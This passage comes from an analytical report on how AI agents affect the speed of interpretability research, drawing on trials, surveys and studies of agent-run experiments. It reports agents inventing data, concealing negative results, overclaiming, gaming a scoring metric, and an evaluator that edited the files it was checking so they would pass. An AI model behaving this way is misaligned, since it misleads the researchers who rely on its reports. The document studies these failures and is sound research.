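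METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part left some tasks out of the trial, and one described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most. Tasks also became hard to time because some developers worked on something else while their agents ran.

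Neither trial closely matches interpretability research. The developers in the first trial knew large, mature codebases well, whereas interpretability researchers often write short-lived code for a model they don't yet know well. The second trial added smaller and newer projects, which are somewhat more similar, but its sample left out too many AI enthusiasts for the results to be conclusive.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, with questions designed to separate speed from value. The median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work in three different ways, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

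An example shows how both answers can be true. Suppose a researcher has 160 hours in a month and plans an analysis that would take all of them by hand. With an agent, the analysis takes 80 hours. The researcher spends the other 80 on extra plots and dashboards that would have taken 320 hours by hand, but are worth only as much as 80 hours of manual work on the planned analysis. The researcher has done 480 hours' worth of tasks in 160 hours, a speedup of 3, but has produced only 1.5 times as much value as without the agent.

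The survey has serious weaknesses. Only about 2% of recipients replied to METR's emails, and they may be unusually keen on AI. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know the earlier trial well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

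### Pull requests, releases and papers

Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracks the pull requests of 802 developers at a company under a "2x mandate", the paper's term. As the share written by AI grew to about 90%, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level.

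These pull requests were as likely to be merged as others with the same author, month and size. But after the mandate, they took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, so the company handled the volume partly by skipping human review. The number that people reviewed still grew about 2.4-fold. Accepted changes increased greatly, but these counts can't show whether customers got more useful software. A mandate also gives developers a reason to produce more pull requests, whereas Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code.

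Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that coding activity rose by up to 180% with AI, but software releases rose by only 30%. A release is a better measure of finished work than a pull request because somebody has decided that the product is ready to use. The closest equivalent in interpretability would be a paper or a tool that other researchers adopt.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists in which the 20% who used coding agents posted more working papers than the rest. This is suggestive for interpretability because social scientists' analysis code probably resembles small-model interpretability code more than commercial software does. But researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents, and productive people may adopt new tools sooner, so the difference doesn't show that agents caused the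 extra papers.

Companies such as Anthropic may also be unusual in how much AI they use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests contained traceable signs of AI. This is a minimum, because much AI-written code carries no label. Still, an academic interpretability group may well use agents less than a company that builds them.

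### Amdahl's law or extra work?

The gap between activity and releases is about what Amdahl's law would predict. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came out 1.3 times as fast, with everything else unchanged, coding must originally have taken

p = (1 − 1/1.3) / (1 − 1/2.8) ≈ 0.36

or 36% of the work behind a release. That is a believable share for software, where people also spend time on design, testing and meetings. But 180% is the largest increase Demirer and colleagues found, and it may not come from the same developers as the 30%, so the agreement is only rough.

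The gap could also come from extra work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as the 800 software fixes at Anthropic. If half of the added activity went into code that no release needed, useful coding would have become only 1.9 times as fast, and p would be 49%. The totals alone can't show how much of the gap comes from extra work and how much from a bottleneck.

METR's survey gives the clearest evidence of extra low-value work. In it, the same month of work looked 3 times as fast by one measure and at most 2 times as valuable by another. Amdahl's law would limit how much faster the whole month could go, but it wouldn't create a gap between the two measures. METR had expected this gap because it thought people were moving towards less valuable tasks that AI had made easier. The longer wait for pull requests to be merged is more direct evidence of a bottleneck, because extra low-value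 work alone wouldn't make accepted changes take longer. Computing power may also limit progress at OpenAI, which expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

An interpretability team could tell these explanations apart by listing its planned experiments before a project began and recording human hours by task. If Amdahl's law were the explanation, hours spent on judgement would stay about the same while routine hours fell. If the team kept adding experiments, it would be using its saved time for extra work. Counting papers across the field would be less informative, because the number of researchers is changing too. At OpenAI, documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026 as the company hired people and moved others over.

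For now, the speedup in interpretability research has to be calculated from evidence about other kinds of work. If routine work takes up 40% of a project's time (p = 0.4) and agents make it twice as fast, the whole project goes 1.25 times as fast. If p is 0.6 and routine work goes five times as fast, the project goes 1.9 times as fast. Most current projects probably fall between these two speedups, before subtracting time spent checking the agents' work. That range overlaps with the gains in value that METR's respondents reported and is well below the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff.

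## Judging whether results are right

How much of the saved time goes back into checking depends on how hard it is to tell a right result from a wrong one. In software, checking is often quick because programmers write tests that compare the code's output with known right answers, and a coding agent can keep editing until every test passes. Nobody can write such tests for the claim that three attention heads copy names, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. The analysis code can also run without an error and still give a misleading result, as it did when the IOI team averaged over the wrong prompts.

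Without tests to pass, an agent also has no clear point at which to stop. Goodfire points out that the agent has to decide whether to accept that an idea failed or try a few more approaches, and how suspicious to be of a result that looks too good. Researchers learn to make these judgments from experience, while Goodfire has found that agents tend to be optimistic.

Interpretability researchers can at least run causal tests like the IOI team's ablations. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it makes the behaviour worse, and sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model receives activations from a corrupted input. Few circuits pass both tests and are also small, and a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. Researchers have to judge whether a figure such as 70% is enough, whereas a software test either passes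 or fails.

### How agents get results wrong

One of the three kinds of error Goodfire describes is "shortcutting", in which an agent that can't fix a bug or download a dataset invents data instead. A typical excuse is that the download is blocked, so the agent will draw the trend people would expect.

In "p-hacking", a term from statistics, the agent makes a negative result sound positive. It may highlight the one input in 100 that worked, or describe an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. If half the examples are true cases, a classifier that labels every example a true case scores 0.67, so 0.5 may be worse than no analysis at all.

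"Eureka-ing" is when an agent mistakes a bug for a discovery. For example, it might report a probe with 100% accuracy without checking whether the answer had leaked into the probe's input.

Goodfire gives examples of these errors but no rates. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted similar errors in 800 agent runs on 100 tasks from seven scientific fields. An AI judge read each run's code, logs and report, and it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50. In 52% of the runs, the agent reported a side effect of its own pipeline as a finding. In 78%, it overclaimed and concealed negative results. Invented results varied much more between models, from 3 runs in 100 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. Better models therefore rarely invent results, but they still misread and oversell them. These rates apply only roughly to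 interpretability.

A number that looks invented may be a real one reported in the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that agents had written about open research problems. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A reviewer who only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misplaced numbers in the labelled data.

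Goodfire uses the term validation debt for agent output that accumulates faster than people can check it. It calls this debt "deep" in software, where people who no longer understand the code need agents for every further change, and "shallow" in experiments, where an unchecked result doesn't stop anyone from working on related questions. That is true of separate experiments, but in a project like IOI, each sweep started from the team's conclusions from the previous one, so an unchecked mistake in the first sweep would have misdirected all the later ones.

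### What false positives cost

Suppose a team tests 100 hypotheses, of which 5 are true. Its tests pass 4 of the 5 true ones and wrongly pass 5% of the 95 false ones, or about 5, so 4 of its roughly 9 positive results are real. Now suppose agents run the tests and their errors raise the false-pass rate to 15%. The team still finds 4 true hypotheses, but about 14 false ones also pass, so only 4 of about 18 positive results are real.

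Somebody has to review every positive result, because the false ones look like the real ones. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) found that people took an average of 2.2 hours to check an interpretability project by rerunning and extending it. The table applies that figure to each positive result and also shows the case where 20 of the 100 hypotheses are true.

| True hypotheses | False-pass rate | Positive results | Share that are real | Review hours | Hours per real finding |
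|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 8.75 | 46% | 19 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 15% | 18.25 | 22% | 40 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 5% | 20 | 80% | 44 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 15% | 28 | 57% | 62 | 3.9 |

In the 400-hour project, the first two rows would put the checking term c at about 0.05 and 0.10. That is manageable, but agents also make it easier to test more hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, 50 of them true, and a false-pass rate of 15%, review would take about 400 hours, as long as the whole project took without AI. If the team tested only the original 100 hypotheses and kept its review time at 19 hours, it could check about half of the 18 positive results and would confirm about two of the four real findings.

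The last two rows show that a team spends far less time on each real finding when more of the hypotheses on its starting list are true, even if its agents make mistakes just as often.

### Comparing agents with published answers

One way to judge an agent is to give it a question that researchers have already answered. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes such a test and explains why its creators came to distrust it. They collected six published circuit analyses. The smallest circuit has 8 heads, which GPT-2 small uses to complete acronyms, and the largest has 64, which LLaMA-7B uses to track which object is in which box. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received each circuit's components, 20 prompts and tools such as activation patching. It averaged 4.5 rounds of experiments and hypotheses per component before writing a description. Claude then grouped the components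 with similar jobs, and GPT-5 matched the descriptions to the published ones.

The agent's answers agreed fairly well with the published ones. But so did those of a simpler system, in which Claude explained a fixed batch of results in one pass. Either designing new experiments added little, or a score based on final answers couldn't detect what it added.

Some of the published answers were also doubtful. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, a small open model, a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label came from work on IOI prompts, where the head may behave more regularly. Even so, a judge that relied on the label would penalise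 an agent for correctly reporting what its experiments showed.

Claude can also match a published answer by remembering or guessing it. When the researchers asked it about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed individual heads by layer and number. During the analysis, it never said it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. It didn't appear to have memorised the box-tracking task, but it could still guess an algorithm similar to the published one.

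To find out whether the agent was relying on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of the same results. An agent relying only on memory would do equally well however much noise they added. Accuracy on the IOI circuit hardly changed until the shuffled version made up more than 70% of the mix, then fell sharply, so the agent was using the evidence. Its steady accuracy at lower noise levels could come from memory or from patterns still visible through the noise.

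The researchers also tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They used the size of the change as the distance between two heads, and scored each grouping by whether heads were closer to their own group than to others. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. An agent can't pass this test by remembering a paper's wording. But the test checks only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and still be wrong about what they do.

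### Running the code as well as reading the report

Bai and colleagues asked whether the work behind a result holds up, instead of whether the result matches a known answer. Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, uses Claude Code with Scribe's notebook tools and receives a project's plan, code and data along with its report. It checks three things:

- Coherence: whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
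- Reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether an agent that hasn't seen the report gets the same results.
- Generalizability: whether the findings hold for a new model, new data or a related task.

One evaluation covered 30 interpretability projects. Agents had replicated published work in ten of them and pursued open-ended questions in another ten, and people had written the remaining ten. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. Many of these failures were ordinary, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and the human-written projects had them too.

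Other problems undermined the conclusions. In a replication of the IOI study, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, which means that on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. In a replication of the acronym study, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got the correct figure, 0.72. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention and the human reviewer missed.

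The human reviewers used the same checklists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others. It agreed with the reviewers more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% when it couldn't run the code or could read only the report. It usually took less than 30 minutes to check an agent's project and about an hour to check a human's.

The 51 extra failures may overstate MechEvalAgent's advantage. It examined each project three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. Three of the paper's authors served as the human reviewers, with one per project, so the study can't show how often two people would have disagreed. Some differences also reflected strictness, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. More worryingly, in early runs the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this.

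The reviewers found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In one, an agent reported a score of +0.13 for a neuron as if it described the whole task, but the number came from translation alone. Alfaqeeh and colleagues often found this kind of error, where a number is reported for the wrong thing, and MechEvalAgent missed it here even with access to all the code.

### Fifty features and a doubtful score

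For SAE features, it is not even clear how to measure whether an explanation is good. Delphi, a widely used tool from the research group EleutherAI, gives a language model texts that activate a feature and prompts it to describe the pattern. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed Delphi's explanations of 50 features from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They judged that 19 (38%) failed at least one of five criteria, which included accounting for most of the feature's activity and being brief.

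Only two of the 19 explanations were plainly false. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and three were hard to read. The other seven described the text that activates the feature when the feature was about what the model would write next. Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could test an explanation on new examples and change a feature's strength to see its effect. They also asked interpretability experts to write explanations using similar tools.

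A language model scores an explanation by using it to predict which texts activate the feature ("detection") and whether highlighted tokens activate it ("fuzzing"). A third method uses embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers. Twenty-seven features had scores from all three methods.

| Source of explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
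| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts had the best score for only one feature, but individual cases suggest that the scores underrate their explanations. Delphi, which never runs an experiment, explained one feature as the phrase "so far" and scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the scoring model handles qualifications poorly. Careful explanations have many qualifications, because more than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker and messier than the top examples.

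The agent seems to have learnt what the score rewards. While working on one feature, it rephrased its explanation 45 times for a gain of 2 percentage points and ran no further experiments. It rarely used its tool for measuring a feature's effect on the output, because the results didn't raise the score. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

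This doesn't prove that the human explanations were better. The experts wrote them to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's own criteria, so judging by those criteria favours them. An explanation that doesn't help anyone predict a feature's activity also has a real weakness, and Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence that many features have no clean explanation. But a team that chose explanations by this score would have rejected nearly all of the experts' work without knowing whether it was wrong.

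### Reviewing as the bottleneck

In his November 2025 talk, Tan, one of MechEvalAgent's creators, argued that the bottleneck in automated interpretability had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their results. Some agents in his examples reported ablation studies that didn't appear in their code. Another "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component was on the agent's own list of components. Tan concluded that automation won't advance the field unless researchers can also automate some of the evaluation.

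Later evidence mostly supports him. Engineering problems made up only 8% of the failures that Fei and colleagues counted. Khan and colleagues found that the three commercial models nearly always formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, scoring 1.94 out of 2. Most failures came later, when the agents had to test those hypotheses. Some of those failures were crashes, however, and agents remain weak at the infrastructure that large models need. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a test of three agents in 13 areas of computer science, identifies their main weakness as experimental rigour, which includes running experiments as well as reporting them faithfully. Tan's claim therefore fits small-model work better than large-model work.

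Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. Code reviewers can rely on tests for some of the checking, but an interpretability team that receives the same number of agent results has to do more of it itself.

### Handing some of the checking to machines

Goodfire uses critic agents to review finished experiments, to watch live sessions and intervene when they notice a shortcut, and to advise researchers on work in progress. It helps if the critic is a different model from the one that did the work, because it may not share that model's blind spots. For example, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire doesn't report how often the critics are right.

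A check on an agent's work has to be able to block the result, because an agent can find a flaw and still report its conclusion. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent identified a critical problem in its own work and then reported the unrevised conclusion anyway. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers comment on two agent-written papers that human experts later rejected. The AI reviewers raised many of the same issues as the experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. The agent's claims matched the verified results only when the system around it required outside checks.

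AI judges also disagree about what should pass. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave 30 agent-written papers to a second AI judge, it passed twice as many as the first. The researchers had more success with a fixed program that traces each number in a paper to the run that produced it. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims the program certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the others were fine too. A team can use the program to shorten the list for human review, but not to reject results.

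For interpretability, a held-out causal test is probably the most useful addition. The researcher first writes down what the explanation predicts for prompts or interventions that the agent hasn't seen, and another person or agent then runs them. The IOI team did something similar when it predicted that repeating the correct name would cause more errors. Scores for final answers are a poor substitute because an agent can score nearly as well without causal testing. When Khan and colleagues removed causal testing from their agent, the share of circuits whose overall task it identified fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

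Suppose the team in the example runs a second test, with the same error rates, on each of the 18 positive results. About 3 of the 4 true findings pass, along with 2 of the 14 false ones. Review time falls from 40 hours to about 12, but the team loses nearly one true finding. This works only if the two tests make independent mistakes. If both use the same faulty set of control prompts, the false findings will pass again.

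Automated code review gives some idea of what a general-purpose checker might catch. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real improvement, since very good engineers had missed these bugs, but Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the review raises. A checker that removed a third of the false findings in the example would leave 13 or 14 positive results and about 30 hours of review. It would have to remove two-thirds to offset the agents' errors. Research errors may also be harder to catch than bugs on a website, because a wrong explanation of an attention head doesn't cause a visible failure.

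### Which checks still need people

Much of this checking is routine because its goals and methods are settled. This includes rerunning code, tracing a number to its source, comparing the code with the plan, and running a held-out test once somebody has designed it. MechEvalAgent already does a version of this work in about a quarter of the time people take, so agents can probably reduce these review hours much as they reduce other routine hours.

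People still have to make the kinds of decisions the IOI team made, such as whether a surprising result is a bug. They also have to decide which result would count against an explanation and whether a score measures anything they care about. Anthropic lists knowing which results to trust among the advantages humans still have, and Bai and colleagues would leave judging novelty, contribution and framing to human reviewers.

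People also have to check the automated evaluators, and Tan admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an agent like MechEvalAgent. The obvious method is to recheck a sample by hand. If an evaluator passes 200 projects, a team that rechecks 20 of them at 2.2 hours each needs 44 hours, more than a working week. Even if the team finds no mistakes, up to about 14% of the 200 projects could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

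## Choosing which hypotheses to test

A team can check every result properly and still waste a project by testing the wrong hypotheses. If automation reduces the effort each experiment takes, this problem could become less serious, because a wrong guess wastes less work, or more serious, because choosing hypotheses well is most of what is left for people to do. The outcome depends largely on whether testing many hypotheses can substitute for choosing good ones.

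### The volume argument and the leverage argument

The volume argument holds that a team that chooses hypotheses badly but tests many of them will find most of what a team with good taste would find, and perhaps a few things that good taste would have rejected. It depends on three premises. The first is that most AI progress is incremental. Anthropic points out that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The second is that each attempt takes little effort with agents, so a team can test ideas it would once have ruled out by reasoning alone. The third is that somebody can tell when an attempt has worked.

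According to the leverage argument, a project's value depends mainly on the question it sets out to answer. One of Owen's participants, P3, called choosing a topic "such high leverage" because a dull or unimportant topic makes the rest of the project less valuable. The argument also assumes that choosing takes few hours, as Owen's interviews suggested, so agents can save little time on it. Nor can more runs repair a bad choice, since running a thousand sweeps instead of one adds little value if nobody needs the question answered. If the argument is right, most of the difference between good and mediocre research would remain even with faster engineering.

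Calculations based on Amdahl's law can't settle this disagreement because they only measure how long tasks take. A choice that takes one hour has little effect on the result, even if it determines whether the next 200 hours are wasted.

Anthropic's account supports both arguments. The company expects acceleration to continue even if Claude never develops good research taste, because each person can direct far more work than before. But it also reports that its employees now produce many more ideas and tools than it can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them. It adds that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

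### One right hypothesis in twenty

Suppose one hypothesis in 20 is right, and testing each one takes 8 hours of routine work and 2 hours of judgement. On average, a researcher needs 20 tests, or 200 hours, to find a right one. The table shows how the number of hours changes when agents speed up the routine work and when the researcher chooses hypotheses that are more likely to be right.

| Situation | Hours per test | Tests per success | Hours per success | Share spent on judgement |
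|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 10 | 20 | 200 | 20% |
| No agents, hit rate doubled | 10 | 10 | 100 | 20% |
| Routine work 10 times as fast | 2.8 | 20 | 56 | 71% |
| Routine work instant | 2 | 20 | 40 | 100% |
| Routine work 10 times as fast, hit rate doubled | 2.8 | 10 | 28 | 71% |

Agents cut the time per success from 200 hours to 56, while doubling the hit rate would have cut it only to 100. Once agents are in use, choosing better hypotheses can save more time than making the agents faster. Doubling the hit rate would then cut the time per success to 28 hours, while making routine work instant would cut it only to 40.

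The volume argument is still partly right. Doubling the hit rate saves 100 hours per success without agents but only 28 with them, because each wrong guess takes much less time to test. If a researcher could double the hit rate by thinking longer before each test, up to 10 extra hours per test would be worthwhile without agents, but only up to 2.8 with them. Agents also reduce the time a researcher has to set aside for bad luck. A 90% chance of at least one success requires planning for 45 tests, which take 450 hours without agents and 126 with them. Agents could even propose much worse hypotheses than people do and still save time overall, as long as at least one in 71 were right.

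These figures all assume that the tests are independent, they never give the wrong answer, and every success is worth the same. The last assumption leaves out most of the leverage argument. A researcher can raise the hit rate by asking easier questions, much as the IOI team did when it chose its task.

The two hours of judgement limit the volume argument in this example. If a program could score each result, an extra test would take almost no human time, and a poor hit rate would mostly add to the computing bill. The evidence on how well agents choose hypotheses therefore looks very different depending on whether a program can score the results.

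### Research problems with a score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is the best support for the volume argument. It studied weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of using a weaker model to train a stronger one without holding it back. The weak model labels examples imperfectly, and the strong model learns from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

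Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days (800 hours in total) and recovered 97%. The agents proposed their own ideas, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings on a forum. The effort cost about $18,000. One of their methods, which recovered 93%, is close to interpretability. The agents trained a probe on the strong model's activations to find a direction that separates true from false, and gave more weight to labels on which the probe and the weak model agreed.

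Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had followed their own taste in those cases, they would have missed results. Anthropic concludes that a large number of ideas might compensate for a lack of taste.

People still made several important choices. They picked the problem, built the datasets, defined the score and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Writing nine vague suggestions can't have taken long, yet they had a large effect. The one-in-20 example is too optimistic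 about agents in this respect, because if 20 hypotheses are variations on one idea, testing all of them may be little better than testing one.

The choice of score also shaped what the agents found. The agents had optimised their methods on a dataset of chat preferences. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths problems but only 47% on coding, and the second best reduced performance on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance improved by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that their own setup was partly responsible, but also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data. They think the bottleneck is moving from proposing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

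Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that setting the direction was the only meaningful role people had in this project, and that the real question is when machines can do that too. Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested part of that question.

Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each method was scored on public benchmarks. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

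That result is weak evidence about whether researchers or agents choose better hypotheses. Each behaviour had about four human ideas and about 150 agent methods. Even if the agents' methods were no better on average, the best one overall would come from an agent about 97% of the time. The researchers also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing a score. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, and a second attempt might have fixed some of them. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It is better evidence that trying many methods works when a program can score them.

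In their other experiment, agents in 30 runs started from one researcher's idea and were free to abandon it after a fair try, while agents in another 30 runs picked their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human directions didn't help either, which seems to contradict the benefit of varied starting points in the weak-to-strong project.

One possible reason is that the newer agents used a better model. Another is that they all began with a survey of published methods, written by other agents, so even the runs without a human direction started with many human ideas. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in one run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%, although a single run is weak evidence. The agents also stayed close to the literature, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods belonged to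 one family based on an earlier paper. The experiment suggests that agents can choose among known approaches to a well-studied problem, but it doesn't test whether they can tell which problem to study.

The choice of benchmarks still mattered, because the agents' improvements didn't generalise when they optimised against a single benchmark instead of several. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

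Few interpretability projects could work this way, because researchers rarely have a score they trust. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment research tasks are hard to supervise, and that both people and agents can miss systematic errors in them and become confident in a wrong answer. Running more experiments on such tasks also produces more unnoticed mistakes.

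### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested a smaller choice that comes up many times a day, which is what to do next in an investigation. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these sessions, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

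In November 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each figure could be off by about 8 percentage points, but the trend across models is upward.

Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the test can't show that models choose better than researchers. When it ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the rates from both tests held generally, and ignoring ties, a team that always followed the model would gain only if its researchers were going wrong at more than two-thirds of such moments. It would be more sensible to ask the model for a second opinion when an investigation seems stuck.

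The judging may also favour the model somewhat. The judge knew how the researcher's step had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's step, so any hidden problems with it would not have come to light. The choices were also limited to what to try next in an investigation someone had already decided to pursue. Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a chain of such decisions. That is a fair description of the exploration stage of a small interpretability project, but it applies much less to the decision to study IOI at all.

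### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues came closest to testing an agent on a whole open-ended project. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model calls, and GPUs for experiments. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They could judge the results in detail because they had spent months on the same question.

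Both questions involved a model's internals, though neither was a circuit study. One was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personas (its stable patterns of behaviour) by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables has become less accurate on new data. The agent had full access to the table model's internals and had to explain why using those internals made its method work.

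The agents did all the engineering without help, except with one bug in the software they ran on. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the persona paper scored 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the detector paper scored 1, a "strong reject".

The agents had more trouble testing hypotheses than coming up with them. Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to the reviewers' own early approaches. The agents then tested those ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped them as soon as the results were poor. Because they began with the most ambitious idea, they ended up with the least interesting ones. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The detector agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different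 one, although it still had 110 hours left before its original deadline.

The reasons for rejection followed from this. After a few signals inside the model had failed, the detector agent claimed that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The agent proposed a detector that used only the model's outputs, but it scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and only 0.60 on real ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The reviewer of the persona paper called the choice of experiments "bizarre" and thought that the traits seemed hand-picked and that one of the measures might be circular. Changing the weights also worked no better than changing activations in a fair comparison. Both reviewers complained that the papers were very hard to follow.

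Testing good ideas badly can undo much of the benefit of fast experiments. If the agents' quick tests in the one-in-20 example wrongly reject two out of three correct hypotheses, only one test in 60 succeeds. The average time per success then rises from 56 hours to 168, close to the 200 hours it took without agents. The loss is permanent if nobody goes back to the rejected ideas, as happened here.

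More resources probably wouldn't have helped these projects, since both agents left over half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent instead spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. It did find a real dataset to work with, which was an improvement, but it still produced nothing new.

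Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them to write up a negative result instead of admitting failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. Still, the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did very well for Chen and colleagues and very badly here. The two setups differed in many ways, but the most likely explanation is that only Chen and colleagues' had a score.

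For interpretability, this favours the leverage argument for now, with one change. The agents were weaker at deciding how hard to test a hypothesis and when to give up on it than at choosing it in the first place. Those decisions come up throughout a project, so a researcher can't make them all at the start and leave the rest to an agent.

### What people learn by writing the code

Researchers may need to have written the code themselves to choose hypotheses well. P8 gave this as a reason for telling Owen that an experiment-running agent would save only days in a project of several months. When the work has never been done before, P8 said, writing the code yourself shows you every decision you have to make, and keeping track of those decisions helps you find the mistake when something goes wrong later. Two of Owen's eight participants were concerned that researchers need to know the details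 of an implementation to understand their results and think of further hypotheses.

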